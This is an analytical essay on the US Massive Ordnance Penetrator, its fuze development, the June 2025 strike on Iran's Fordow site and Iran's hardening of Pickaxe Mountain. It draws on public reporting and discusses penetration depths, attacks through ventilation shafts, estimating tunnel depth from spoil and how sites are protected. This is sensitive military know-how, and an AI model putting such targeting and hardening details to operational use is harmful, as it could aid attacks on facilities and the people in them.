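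The Air Force had planned to field the fuze in fiscal year 2022. The main obstacle was building realistic test targets. DTRA's construction ran late and over budget, the pandemic held up labour and supplies, and the programme lost its priority at the test range. The Air Force took money from the full-scale tests and cut the small-scale ones by about half. It did no significant testing of the fuze in fiscal year 2023.

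The smart fuze was still unfinished when B-2s dropped 14 MOPs on Iran in June 2025. In its first annual report after the attack, DOT&E urged the Air Force to keep paying for tests so that it could complete "adequate testing and eventual fielding" of the fuze. Air & Space Forces Magazine therefore goes too far in describing the attack as having validated the latest modifications and concluded the testing. DOT&E also identified the version in service as the one from the 2017 tests, so most likely the bombs that hit Fordow had the older kind of fuze and their crews depended on analysts having worked out the layout correctly.

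### Whether the bomb was built for Fordow

Four days after the attack, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters how the weapon was developed (Lopez, 2025, *'Historically successful' strike on Iranian nuclear site*). He said that in 2009, intelligence officials showed a DTRA officer photographs of a large construction project in the mountains of Iran. The officer and a colleague studied the site and concluded that the United States had no weapon that could destroy it. They then began working with industry to develop the GBU-57. Caine said that the tests had "a single purpose", to destroy this target. TWZ also calls Fordow the bomb's "primary driver", but adds that the MOP can destroy other sites.

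Read literally, this account cannot be right, because by the start of 2009 DTRA had been working on the MOP for more than four years. It had set one off in a tunnel and begun dropping others from a B-52. Reports of the 2007 test already gave the weight as 30,000 pounds, and the mock-up in the B-2 trainer that December was about as long as the final weapon. Caine's account of Fordow therefore explains neither why the programme began nor the bomb's size. American intelligence may have known about the site before DTRA's officer did, but Caine did not claim that the site influenced the 2004 decision.

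Deep burial in general explains that decision much better. The Pentagon had told Congress in 2001 that it could not threaten all of the world's buried sites, and the MOP was to weigh six times as much as the GBU-28. Knowledge of what other countries had built clearly changed the design, so the MOP passes the two-part test as a reaction to hard and deeply buried targets in general. The Air Force's 2011 budget request still listed the targets by type (command posts, air defences, missile sites and weapons plants) without naming a country.

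Fordow may be part of the reason the Pentagon moved from testing the bomb to buying it. In 2007 a purchase was only a possibility, but by August 2009 the Pentagon was asking for money to speed the bomb into service. President Obama revealed Fordow's existence the following month. The timing fits Caine's story, but the request had support from Pacific Command, whose area included North Korea, as well as from Central Command, which covered the Middle East. In October a Pentagon spokesman, Bryan Whitman, also said that there was no "urgent" reason for the bomb, though this is weak evidence because officials had good reason to play down a plan to attack Iran. Even if Fordow did speed up the schedule, that doesn't meet the second condition, which requires a change in the design.

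The case for the redesign that began in 2012 is much stronger. If the Wall Street Journal's reports are correct, tests had shown that the MOP could not destroy some Iranian sites, and the Pentagon altered the fuze and guidance in response. That would satisfy both conditions. DOT&E's summaries independently confirm that the Air Force redesigned part of the weapon and tested it against jamming, although they don't connect the work to Fordow. The Journal's first report left open whether Iran had added protection in response to the MOP or the sites had been too deep from the start. The redesign would be a second round between the two sides only in the first case.

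The link to Fordow is weaker again for the smart fuze. By 2018, DTRA's two specialists had been studying that site for about nine years, including its ventilation shafts and the spoil from its tunnels, but the new fuze was for places that the United States knew much less about. The 2019 budget request referred to additional targets in "multiple Combatant Commands", and DOT&E later told the Air Force to reassess the need against "legacy and pacing threats" ("pacing" is the Pentagon's usual term for China).

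### The next penetrator

TWZ's *GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator's Results From Iran Strike Will Inform Its Future* says that in July 2025 two DTRA officials told reporters they were waiting for the intelligence agencies' full battle damage assessment of the attack, so that they could compare it with their own computer predictions. They also wanted to know whether each bomb had performed as planned and how to improve the next generation of weapons. The predictions needed checking because DOT&E had found significant differences between the models and the results of the three-bomb test in 2016, and a year later it was still asking DTRA for better models. An attack on a real mountain could provide data that no test range had, but only if someone could find out what had happened underground.

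The Air Force was already planning a successor, the Next Generation Penetrator. A 2010 briefing had shown a version with its own engine. In February 2024 the service published a request for a warhead of 22,000 pounds or less that would land within 2.2 metres of its aim point 90 per cent of the time. The request gave no weight for the complete weapon, although Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's MOPs Crushed Iranian Nuclear Site. Now for a New Version* treats 22,000 pounds as the limit for the whole weapon.

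If that assumption is right, the new bomb will be lighter than the MOP, but it could penetrate as deeply if it were narrower. By the penetration equation, a 22,000-pound bomb as wide as the MOP would go about 20 per cent less deep at the same speed if the MOP weighs its nominal 30,000 pounds, or about 14 per cent less if the MOP weighs the 27,125 pounds listed in the directory. A 22,000-pound bomb 27 or 28 inches wide would match the MOP's depth but have less room for explosive. High accuracy could make up for some of that loss, because later bombs would be more likely to hit rock that earlier ones had already broken.

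Applied Research Associates, an engineering company, announced on 5 September 2025 that it had won a two-year contract to design and test prototypes of the Next Generation Penetrator, with Boeing supplying the tail kit. The Air Force had asked for about ten small-scale warheads and three to five full-scale ones. According to Inside Defense's *Air Force picks ARA to build Next Generation Penetrator*, the Air Force planned to finish demonstrating the prototype by the end of fiscal year 2027. It had also considered adding a rocket motor, which would let a bomber release the weapon further from the target's defences.

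The size of the aircraft helps explain the new penetrator's lower weight. The B-2 has two bomb bays and can carry one MOP in each. Its successor, the B-21, which the Air Force hopes to bring into service in 2027, is smaller and has a lower payload. *B-21 Raider Has Released Its First Weapon* (Trevithick, 2026) notes that the B-21 appears to have a single large central bay. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Air Force was expected to fit the MOP to the B-21 as well, but that it was unclear which aircraft would carry the new penetrator. If the B-21 has room for only one such bomb, an attack with 14 of them would take 14 B-21s instead of seven B-2s. A large gain in depth would require a much heavier penetrator, which would probably fit neither bomber.

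A nuclear weapon would avoid that problem, and the idea has returned. Senate budget papers from 2026 include $77 million for a new nuclear bomb, the B94, the Israeli news site ynet reported in November (אדלסון, 2026, in *בונקרים על הכוונת*). It is the first new designation for an air-dropped American nuclear weapon since 1991. Experts believe the B94 is meant for fortified underground sites, including the kind Iran is building, but the Pentagon has not confirmed this.

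DTRA has been rebuilding its test sites in New Mexico. In August 2025 it opened a concrete plant at White Sands for full-scale test structures. That November the Department of the Interior's *Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), White Sands Missile Range (WSMR), Tunnel Project* (2025) sought contractors to repair Tunnel 7 at ALT-SHIST, a DTRA site on the range. In September 2026 *Work At Underground Test Site A New Indicator Of Possible Strikes* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that DTRA was arranging further construction there, without competitive bidding, for a classified live-fire test.

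Trevithick connected this work to Pickaxe Mountain, an Iranian tunnel complex in granite that the United States had not attacked. Its main rooms may be 100 metres down, and Cook (2026) judges in *What a US nuclear strike on Iran's Pickaxe Mountain could look like* that the MOP would struggle to destroy them. CNN reported the same month that the United States was developing ways to strike the site, according to ynetnews' *Iran accelerates construction at deeply buried nuclear site* (2026). The connection is plausible, but DTRA has other uses for a tunnel. The smart fuze still needs a test against a realistic full-scale underground target, and the prototypes of the new penetrator will need a target before the end of fiscal year 2027.

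## The June 2025 attack on Fordow

Fordow lies inside a mountain 29 kilometres north of Qom, directly under the ridge, where the mountain gives it the most cover. It is an estimated 80 to 90 metres underground, protected by rock and a great deal of reinforced concrete, according to CISAC's *The US Strike on Iran's Nuclear Sites* (2025). The plant has a floor area of about 54,000 square feet (5,000 square metres), smaller than a football pitch, according to CSIS's *What Operation Midnight Hammer Means for the Future of Iran's Nuclear Ambitions*.

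That space held about 3,000 centrifuges in 16 cascades, which are groups of machines connected so that each stage enriches the gas a little further. Six cascades used the IR-1, an old design, and ten used the more advanced IR-6. A 2015 agreement with the United States and other powers barred Iran from enriching uranium at Fordow. Iran started again after the United States left the agreement in 2018, and by 2025 the plant was producing uranium enriched to 60 per cent, below the 90 per cent or so that weapons designers prefer.

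People and equipment entered through six tunnel entrances, and air passed through shafts that opened on the mountainside. At a briefing on 26 June 2025, General Caine showed reporters a photograph of the site from June 2008, before Iran had finished it. In the transcript, Iran Watch's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Joint Chiefs of Staff Chairman* (2025), Caine points out three holes: a main exhaust shaft with a ventilation shaft on either side. He then describes the targets as two ventilation shafts. His remarks don't make clear whether Fordow had three openings in total or a cluster of three at each of two places.

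### Operation Midnight Hammer

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025. It attacked Fordow's air defences but had no bomb that could reach the halls, and it appears not to have struck the plant itself. Satellite images from 19 June show 16 dump trucks near the tunnels. By the time the United States attacked, Iran had sealed all six entrances with rock and sand and put concrete caps on the shafts.

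Caine thought the caps were a defence against bombing. TWZ thought Iran was sealing the site against a ground raid, and noted that the caps would also have kept soldiers out of the shafts. Either way, the caps pass the two-part test, because Iran expected an attack and altered the site because of it. They may not have been a response to the MOP in particular.

Seven B-2s flew east from the United States for 18 hours while other bombers headed over the Pacific as decoys. Caine gave the timings the morning after the attack, in the briefing transcribed in Iran Watch's *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2025). The first bomber released two MOPs over Fordow at about 2:10 a.m. Iranian time on 22 June, the first time the United States had used the MOP in combat. Within 25 minutes, American weapons had struck Fordow, the larger enrichment site at Natanz and the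 nuclear complex at Isfahan. Fighters flew ahead of the bombers to attack air defences. Iranian fighters stayed on the ground, and Caine knew of no shots fired at the bombers.

At Isfahan the United States used more than two dozen Tomahawk cruise missiles, fired from a submarine and timed to arrive last so that they would not give the raid away. Caine described the targets as "key surface infrastructure", and CSIS suggests they may not have required a deep penetrator. That is true of the uranium conversion plant, which stands above ground, but Isfahan also has a tunnel complex where Iran was thought to keep much of its uranium enriched to 60 per cent. *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, by Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, reports visible damage to the tunnel entrances and says that nobody outside knows what happened further in. All three work at the Institute for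 Science and International Security, a Washington group that studies nuclear programmes through satellite images. The paper raises the possibility that the missiles carried newer warheads with more penetrating power. The Pentagon did not answer the three researchers' questions about this.

### Why the count is 12

Twelve of the 14 MOPs fell on Fordow and two on Natanz. On 22 June Caine said only that the bombers had dropped 14 MOPs on two target areas. Four days later he said that six bombs had gone to each of two shafts at Fordow. PBS News reported that an American official had given the Associated Press the same split of 12 and two. Lopez, writing for the Pentagon's news service, also reported "a dozen" at Fordow. The total matches the capacity of the seven B-2s, which can carry 14 MOPs.

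Other counts mostly date from the first days. The Daily Tribune (2025), a Philippine newspaper, reported six bombs from three B-2s. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S., Israel Attack Iranian Nuclear Targets* describes a single bomb at each site, though it also mentions six craters at Fordow. White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt spoke of "fourteen" bombs while defending the result at Fordow, but that was the total for both sites.

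Commercial satellite images show six holes in the mountain, in two groups of three. This is consistent with the figure of 12 bombs, because more than one can enter the same hole, but it leaves some doubt about where each bomb went. Brumfiel, writing before Caine's second briefing, thought the bombers might have dropped the MOPs in pairs, with the first of each pair breaking up the rock for the second. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that people had mistaken the vents for three separate strike points, and that at each place one bomb removed the cap and the other five went down the centre hole. Most of the bombs entered the main shafts by Hegseth's account, but perhaps only two in each group did by Brumfiel's.

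### Through the shafts

The bombs could not have penetrated all the rock above Fordow's halls. By the estimates given earlier, even repeated hits on one spot could not collapse a tunnel in strong rock much more than 40 metres down, and the halls are about twice that deep.

The attackers aimed at two shafts that the builders had already dug. According to Caine, the first bomb at each shaft knocked off the concrete cap. The next four were to fall down the open shaft at more than 1,000 feet (305 metres) per second and explode in the "mission space", meaning the rooms below. The sixth was a spare, in case an earlier bomb or aircraft failed. The attackers therefore used two of their 12 bombs, one at each shaft, to remove Iran's concrete.

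Each bomb had its own impact angle, heading and fuze setting. At 305 metres per second, a bomb would fall through a straight shaft 80 to 90 metres deep in a little under three-tenths of a second. A fuze error of a hundredth of a second would move the explosion by three metres. The planners relied for this timing on DTRA's two specialists, who had studied the site for more than 15 years.

In the open, blast spreads in all directions and weakens quickly, but tunnel walls confine it, so it can wreck machinery far from the explosion even if the roof holds. Four MOPs together carry nearly ten tonnes of explosive. Caine said the damage came mainly from blast and overpressure "ripping through the open tunnels", and did not mention roofs collapsing.

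In 1997 George Ullrich recommended attacking the "umbilicals" of buried sites. The raid on Fordow did this by targeting its ventilation. A ventilation shaft can give bombs a way in, and Albright and colleagues consider the ventilation system critical to the site. Destroying it would have shut Fordow down for some time even if no bomb had reached the halls.

A bomb might not have reached the halls if the shafts were too narrow or not straight enough for a bomb as long as the MOP, and the Pentagon has not said how wide or straight they were. Debris could also have stopped it. By Young's equation, a MOP moving at 1,000 feet per second would stop after about 18 metres of loose rubble, so if the early explosions choked the shaft, the later bombs may have gone off well above the halls.

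Caine said that every bomb had gone "exactly where they were intended to go". He said the military knew that the bombs were in good order, that the crews had released them correctly, and that the bombs had hit their aim points and exploded. The grouping of the holes around the shafts supports the claim about accuracy. None of this shows how deep the bombs were when they exploded. The flash that one pilot said "literally looked like daylight" does not show this either, because it could have come from the bombs that removed the caps, which would have gone off near the surface, or from a blast in the shaft that vented upwards.

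So the attack is good evidence that B-2s can put several MOPs on a small target in quick succession, at least when the defenders don't shoot back, but it is hardly evidence of how far the MOP can go through solid rock. The strike on Natanz doesn't help much either. Albright and colleagues laid a picture of its underground halls under construction over one taken after the attack, and concluded that the two MOPs had probably gone straight into a hall. But those halls are cut-and-cover, so the bombs had no thick rock to get through.

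### Months or years

President Trump announced on the night of the attack that Iran's main enrichment plants had been "completely and totally obliterated". Within days, reporters learned of a classified assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. An official told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public, that the DIA had found the attack did only limited damage to Fordow's centrifuges and delayed the nuclear programme by "a few months" at most. The Council on Foreign Relations gives the DIA's estimate of the delay as less than six months.

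Hegseth attacked the press for its coverage and read out the caveats in the DIA's assessment. The DIA had written it about a day and a half after the attack and noted that a proper assessment would need weeks of data. The agency had low confidence in its findings, had not coordinated them with other agencies, and relied on several "linchpin assumptions". If any of these were wrong, the result could be overturned. Hegseth added that the DIA had also judged severe damage likely in the same document. The assessment was meant to help commanders decide whether to strike again. Hegseth had an obvious interest in playing down the assessment, but a senior DIA official also described it as preliminary, according to CBS News (2025).

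The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, gave a much longer estimate on 25 June. Citing a source that had proved reliable, he said Iran would need years to rebuild "several key Iranian nuclear facilities". The passage Hegseth read out did not name the facilities, so it is not certain that Fordow was one. On 2 July the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department's internal assessments put the delay at one to two years, probably closer to two.

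These estimates conflict less than the argument over them suggested, because Ratcliffe was talking about the time needed to rebuild damaged plants and the DIA about the delay to the whole programme. If Iran still had its enriched uranium and some spare centrifuges, it could resume work on a small scale long before it restored Fordow. The agencies have not published their assumptions, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap comes from different evidence rather than different definitions.

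Later events fit the longer estimates better. Five months after the attack, Albright and colleagues judged that Iran could not enrich uranium in any significant way or make centrifuges in large numbers. Iranian officials said they had stopped enriching because of the damage at Natanz and Fordow, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. But Iran may have chosen not to rebuild because it expected more bombing, and the United States and Israel did attack again in 2026. The lack of visible recovery therefore doesn't prove that the DIA misjudged Iran's ability to recover. Iran may also have enriched uranium secretly, since inspectors have not been able to verify that it has stopped.

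### The halls

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, wrote in September 2025 that Fordow was "expected to have suffered very significant damage". The agency was inferring this, because its inspectors had not been inside. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, had explained the day after the attack that such damage was likely because the bombs carried a great deal of explosive and centrifuges are extremely sensitive to vibration.

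Governments with better intelligence, or with people at the site, gave differing accounts of the damage. Israel's Atomic Energy Commission said the attack had destroyed critical infrastructure at Fordow and left the plant inoperable. Israeli military officials told the New York Times that the site was substantially damaged but not destroyed. An Iranian government spokesperson denied any "irreversible damage", while the foreign ministry's spokesman conceded that Iran's nuclear installations had been badly damaged. Nearly all of these statements could be true if the plant cannot run but Iran could eventually repair it.

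Satellite images show that by mid-July 2025 Iran had built roads to the northern and southern impact points and covered the craters with soil, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Iran Update*. A crane stood briefly near one of the shaft holes, probably so that Iran could examine the damage. By 2 November the crane was gone and the holes were full of earth. The tunnel entrances were still blocked, and Albright and colleagues thought it likely that nobody had gone in.

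This is strong evidence that Fordow was out of use, because a working enrichment plant needs air and a way in, and Fordow seemed to have neither. The images cannot show whether the halls are intact, and the experts who studied the first pictures disagreed about this. ThePrint's *Post-US strike satellite images show 'severe damage' to Fordow, but experts disagree* reported that Albright believed the MOPs had "just punched through".

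Caine acknowledged that the Pentagon's account of the damage underground came from computer models. The Pentagon's models had poorly predicted the results of the three-bomb test in 2016, and the attack on Fordow used six bombs per shaft. Hegseth told reporters that anyone who wanted to know the state of the site would need "a big shovel", because no one was down there to look.

Israel may have caused some of the damage, since it struck Fordow again shortly after the B-2s left. The 2026 war seems to have done less damage. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Institute for Science and International Security found little new damage at the enrichment plants, because the attackers had concentrated on sites connected with building a weapon.

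### The centrifuges

A bomb can ruin a centrifuge hall without bringing down the roof, because the rotors spin so fast that a shock or a sudden loss of power can make them crash. Most outside experts therefore expect that Fordow lost many of its machines, even if the rock held.

In September 2025 the institute concluded that the attacks had "destroyed or made inoperative" every installed centrifuge at Iran's three enrichment plants, nearly 22,000 machines, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). About one in seven were at Fordow. The headline overstates the finding, because an undamaged centrifuge with no electricity is also inoperative, and Iran could use it again. The institute cautioned that there were no data on how many centrifuges had survived, Israel National News reported.

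Al-Monitor (2025) reported more cautiously that November that the attacks had completely destroyed one of the three plants and "at least badly damaged" the others. The destroyed plant was evidently the above-ground pilot plant at Natanz, which Israel had bombed, so Fordow was one of those at least badly damaged.

Contamination may make it harder to find out more. The centrifuges contain uranium hexafluoride, a gas that forms toxic compounds if it leaks and reacts with moisture in the air. Those compounds would hamper any attempt to restart the plant. CSIS suggests that Iran could have reduced this danger by filling the hall with an inert gas before the attack, but there is no public evidence that it did.

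Iran had also built centrifuges that it never installed. Nobody outside the country knows how many there are or where they are. Destroying every machine at Fordow would not have affected those centrifuges.

### The uranium

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent when the war began. CSIS, using an earlier figure of about 400 kilograms, cites the agency's view that this was enough for nine nuclear weapons if enriched further. Iran had already done most of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade, and the uranium, unlike a centrifuge hall, can be moved by truck.

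Part of the dispute was whether Iran had moved its enriched uranium before the attack. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the DIA's early report said that Iran had moved most of the stock. Hegseth said that he had seen no intelligence showing this, but did not directly answer when reporters asked whether all of it had been inside Fordow. The dump trucks in the satellite images are weak evidence of a removal, because CSIS thought they were there to help seal the tunnels, which would require truckloads of earth.

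Albright and colleagues report that in November 2025 the IAEA still believed the uranium had not left Isfahan, Fordow and Natanz, although Iran could have moved it within those sites. The institute later estimated that between 265 and 287 kilograms might be buried at Isfahan and as much as 80 at Fordow, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*. If so, Fordow held less than a fifth of the stock, and even a perfect strike there would have left most of it untouched. The Arms Control Association thinks the 60 per cent uranium likely survived, though it may be hard to dig out.

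The IAEA has become less certain over time. In February 2026 it wrote that it could not provide "any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium, according to WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. By November 2026 Iran had still not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the agency's only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the agency's board that no technical obstacle was keeping inspectors out.

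The agency is also looking for a fourth enrichment plant. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel started bombing that day. Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report in which the agency admitted it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained any nuclear material.

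## How Iran has dug deeper and closed weak points

In July 2020 an explosion destroyed the above-ground workshop at Natanz where Iran assembled its centrifuges. Albright and colleagues attribute the blast to Israeli sabotage. Later that year Ali Akbar Salehi, who headed Iran's nuclear programme, announced that work had started on an underground replacement. It lies under Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La, known in English as Pickaxe Mountain, two kilometres south of the Natanz enrichment plant, according to CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026).

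Under the two-part test, the move underground counts as a reaction to sabotage, because an attack on a surface building led Iran to put the next one in a mountain. Iran had been digging there for more than four years before the United States first dropped a MOP in combat. The bomb may still have influenced the depth. It had been in service since 2011, the American press had linked it to Iran's buried sites since 2012, and a workshop that only had to keep out saboteurs would hardly need tens of metres of rock above it. But Iran has not explained how it chose the depth, and a mountain next to Natanz was convenient anyway.

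The main enrichment halls at Natanz are only eight metres down. *Iran's Natanz Tunnel Complex* (Albright, Burkhard and Hannah, 2022) judged that the new halls under the mountain would be deeper than Fordow's. The mountain also had room for much more than a workshop. Two months before the American attack, *New Security Perimeter Around Mt. Kolang Gaz La Secret Nuclear Tunnel Complexes* (Albright and Burkhard, 2025) warned that Iran could secretly install a few thousand advanced centrifuges there. According to a summary of *Israel Believes Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain* (Norman, Peled and Ward, 2026), Iran told the IAEA in 2021 only that it planned nuclear activities at the site, and it has never let inspectors in.

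### Estimating depth from spoil heaps

The most widely quoted depth for Pickaxe Mountain, 80 to 100 metres, comes from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute that analysed satellite images for the Associated Press in 2023. UNB's *Pickaxe Mountain*, which carries the Associated Press text, describes two entrances on the east side and two on the west, each 6 metres wide and 8 metres tall, with large mounds of spoil outside. The centre estimated the depth from the size of those mounds and other satellite data.

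Analysts can roughly estimate a tunnel's depth from its spoil. A tunnel of those dimensions has a cross-section of at most 48 square metres, so a kilometre of it yields up to 48,000 cubic metres of solid rock. Broken rock takes up more space, perhaps half as much again, so the heap would be up to about 72,000 cubic metres. An analyst can measure the heap, calculate the tunnel's length, assume a route and use a map to find the height of the mountain above the tunnel's end.

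The weak step in the depth estimate is the assumed tunnel route. CSIS points out that a tunnel produces the same amount of spoil whether it runs level, up or down. A slope of one in twenty changes the height by 50 metres over a kilometre, so two tunnels with identical heaps could end 100 metres apart in height if one climbs and the other descends. Some of the spoil also comes from rooms rather than tunnels. An error of tens of metres is quite possible. Gambrell (2026) notes in *What to know about Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* that Iran has kept digging since 2023 and that some experts think the site is deeper.

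Two much larger figures are almost certainly wrong. Scientific American's *Ancient geology could insulate Iran's nuclear centrifuges from bombing* (2026) gives the tunnels a "5,275-foot shield" of rock, although the same article puts them a little over 300 feet down. The 5,275-foot figure equals 1,608 metres, and CP24's *What is Pickaxe Mountain, the Iranian nuclear-linked site threatened by Trump* (2026) gives the peak's height as about 1,600 metres above sea level, so the figure is evidently the mountain's elevation. The rock above the tunnels could be that thick only if they were at sea level, far below the plateau on which the mountain stands.

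The Irish Times' *Suspected Iranian nuclear site may be beyond Trump's reach* (2026), citing the Institute for Science and International Security, puts the chambers about 2,000 feet (610 metres) deeper than Fordow's. That would make them about 700 metres deep, as deep as the deepest command complexes in the National Research Council's study. The 2,000-foot figure may come from comparing the heights of the two mountains.

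### Granite or andesite

CSIS and President Trump both describe the mountain as granite, but Scientific American describes it as andesite, a volcanic rock, with bands of limestone. The magazine's account is more convincing because it fits the region's geology, a chain of extinct volcanoes that formed when an ocean floor slid beneath the Eurasian plate.

The difference hardly affects how deep a bomb would go, because depth depends only weakly on the strength of intact rock. The Mohs scale, on which Scientific American rates andesite at 7, is a poor guide to how well rock resists a bomb because it measures resistance to scratching.

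Cracks in the rock probably matter more. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025), in *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, report a steady flow of water from the main eastern entrance, the only one of the four that Iran had not substantially stabilised. They suspect the builders ran into unexpected geology. Water needs a path through rock, so the rock near that entrance is probably fractured. A MOP would go a little deeper there than in sound rock, but would still stop far short of halls 80 metres down.

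Digging deeper than Fordow therefore gains Iran little against the MOP, because Fordow's halls were already out of the bomb's reach through solid rock. That is why the attackers aimed down the shafts. The extra rock is more useful against weapons that the United States has not used. Al-Monitor's *Iran's Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump's military options* (2026) reports that a secretive Pentagon agency has hurried to test munitions that may go deeper than the MOP. A few metres could also matter against a small nuclear penetrator, whose limit of about 85 metres falls within the estimated depth of the site. But Trump said in October 2026 that he would not use a nuclear weapon in the war, according to The News International's *US may need to strike Iran's Pickaxe Mountain, says Trump* (2026).

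### Protecting the entrances

The rock above a tunnel is thinnest near its portal. A level tunnel that enters a 30-degree slope has 18 metres of rock above it after about 31 metres, and 40 metres of rock after about 69. In strong rock, a single MOP could therefore collapse such a tunnel up to about 30 metres from the portal, and repeated hits might collapse it up to about 70 metres in. Attacking the tunnel would be even easier if a cruise missile could fly straight through the door.

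Iran has lengthened several of Pickaxe Mountain's tunnels outwards by building a frame in front of the portal and heaping rock and earth over it. This adds cover where the mountain provides the least. Iran began this well before the 2025 bombing. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update* (2022) shows a covered extension on the east side in May 2022. In July and August 2025, crews covered a long extension on the east side with dirt and rock, and by November they had added rock to one on the west side.

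The entrances also follow a U-shaped bend, which CSIS says could stop a missile from flying straight down the tunnel and reduce the shock wave that reaches the rooms. At Isfahan, where the tunnels already existed, Iran instead put barriers outside the northern entrance, which Albright and colleagues call "cruise missile chicane barriers". One is a wedge that widens from about 1.5 metres to 4 metres, and the other, further up the road, is about 4 metres thick. Vehicles have to take a curved path around them, which a missile aimed at the door probably could not follow.

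If a site has several entrances, an attacker must close them all. The institute's second *Imagery Update* (2022) reported that Iran had added a fourth entrance at Pickaxe Mountain by October of that year. CSIS counted five in September 2025, including one to the south with a bank of earth in front of it. Extra entrances also give people a way out if one collapses, but each is another place for guards to defend and foreign analysts to watch.

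Iran can also block the entrances itself. In 2007 it built a separate, smaller tunnel complex under a neighbouring peak. In August 2025 it laid thick concrete slabs over the entrances to this complex and began burying them. Dirt blocked the lower entrance by 30 August and both entrances by mid-November. This protects whatever is inside from missiles and raiders, but it also prevents anyone from working there. Albright and colleagues think Iran may be sealing in stored assets. A truck left the area on 18 June 2025, four days before the American attack, so Iran may have moved enriched uranium there from Natanz.

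### Stronger concrete

Concrete is most useful where a site has no thick rock above it, such as at a shaft or portal. The United States used two of its 12 bombs on the caps over Fordow's two shafts. Iran has since capped the hole that the MOPs made at Natanz. Israel bombed Taleghan 2, a building in the Parchin military complex, in 2024, and Iran has enclosed its new roof in what the Institute for Science and International Security (2026) calls a concrete "sarcophagus". Piles of earth on the hill above suggest that Iran plans to bury the building as well.

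Iranian engineers have worked on high-strength concrete, but it is not publicly known whether any of these structures contain it. Stronger concrete would probably help only modestly. If concrete behaves roughly as rock does in Young's formula, doubling its strength would cut a bomb's penetration depth by about a fifth, and quadrupling it would cut the depth by about a third.

A slab a metre or two thick would not stop a MOP, though it might set the bomb off early. It would be more effective against smaller penetrators such as the BLU-109.

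### Hiding the air supply

Ventilation was the weak point at Fordow, and the attackers knew the site well. Israel had taken plans of it from Iran's nuclear archive in 2018, according to Israel Hayom's *What is Iran's secretive Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site* (2026). Far less is publicly known about the inside of Pickaxe Mountain. CSIS expects Iran to have learned from the attack on Fordow, but cannot tell from public sources whether the new site has similar ventilation shafts.

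Iran could have protected the air supply in several ways, though no public evidence shows which it chose. A bend in a shaft would stop a bomb from falling all the way to the rooms. More shafts would require more bombs. The attack on Fordow used six per shaft, so an attack on four shafts at that rate would take 24 MOPs and 12 B-2s. Iran could also have drawn air through the entrances instead of separate shafts, which would leave no shaft openings on the mountainside to find, but blocking the entrances would then also cut off the air.

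Cooling equipment is harder to hide because much of it has to stand outside. In late August and early September 2025 Iran spread at least 19 chillers around the Natanz complex, probably to protect them from another strike. Because the chillers were disconnected, Albright and colleagues also took this as a sign that the plant was not running.

### The surge of 2026

CSIS compared six years of radar images of Pickaxe Mountain from the Sentinel-1 satellites. Radar works at night and through cloud. Flat, undisturbed desert looks dark in the images, while buildings, walls and graded roads reflect the signal strongly. By comparing images over time and checking them against ordinary photographs, CSIS identified three phases:

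| Period | Main finding |
|---|---|
| 2020 to April 2024 | Heavy construction and the initial layout of the site |
| April 2024 to January 2026 | Less change, apart from some work in late 2025 |
| From January 2026 | Heavy use of every road and harder surfaces near the portals |

In the latest phase, the radar reflections grew stronger while the area of bare soil shrank. Fresh digging would have exposed more soil, so CSIS concluded that Iran was using the site more and probably fitting out the inside. Detailed photographs from July and August 2026 support this, showing new concrete on the roads and portals, and crews flattening the spoil heaps and carting spoil away. Removing spoil will make it harder to estimate how much Iran digs in future.

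These phases help settle an earlier disagreement. In October 2025 CSIS said that Iran had stepped up construction since the American attack. *Inside the Discovery of New Activity at Pickaxe Mountain* (Taddonio, 2025) reports that a joint investigation by the Washington Post and PBS Frontline found the same. But Albright and colleagues saw only the late stages of work already under way before the war, with no expansion or acceleration. The later radar analysis puts the months after the attack in the quieter period, which fits their view better.

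The surge began when Iran was expecting another attack. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that images from 10 February showed a rush to protect the site, and that Iran was taking advantage of delays in any American or Israeli strike since protests began on 28 December. The work done on the entrances then passes the two-part test as a reaction to the threat of bombing, but fitting out the rooms may just have been the next stage of construction.

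### The centrifuges that Israel says Iran moved

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Israeli intelligence believed Iran had moved thousands of centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain after the June 2025 war. When reporters asked Trump about it, he said "they may have, we don't have it on record" (Sutherland and Cleary, 2026, *What Is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran's Underground Nuclear Site That Trump Is Threatening?*). He added that centrifuges meant nothing without uranium, and that the United States was following the uranium.

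CSIS could neither confirm nor refute the Israeli claim. It saw continuous building, no increase in security inside the perimeter and no vehicles other than construction traffic. It doubted that Iran could yet enrich uranium there. Albright (2026), in *What to Know About Pickaxe Mountain*, also judged that the site was not operating. Neither finding rules out the Israeli claim, because Iran could use an unfinished tunnel to store the centrifuges it never installed.

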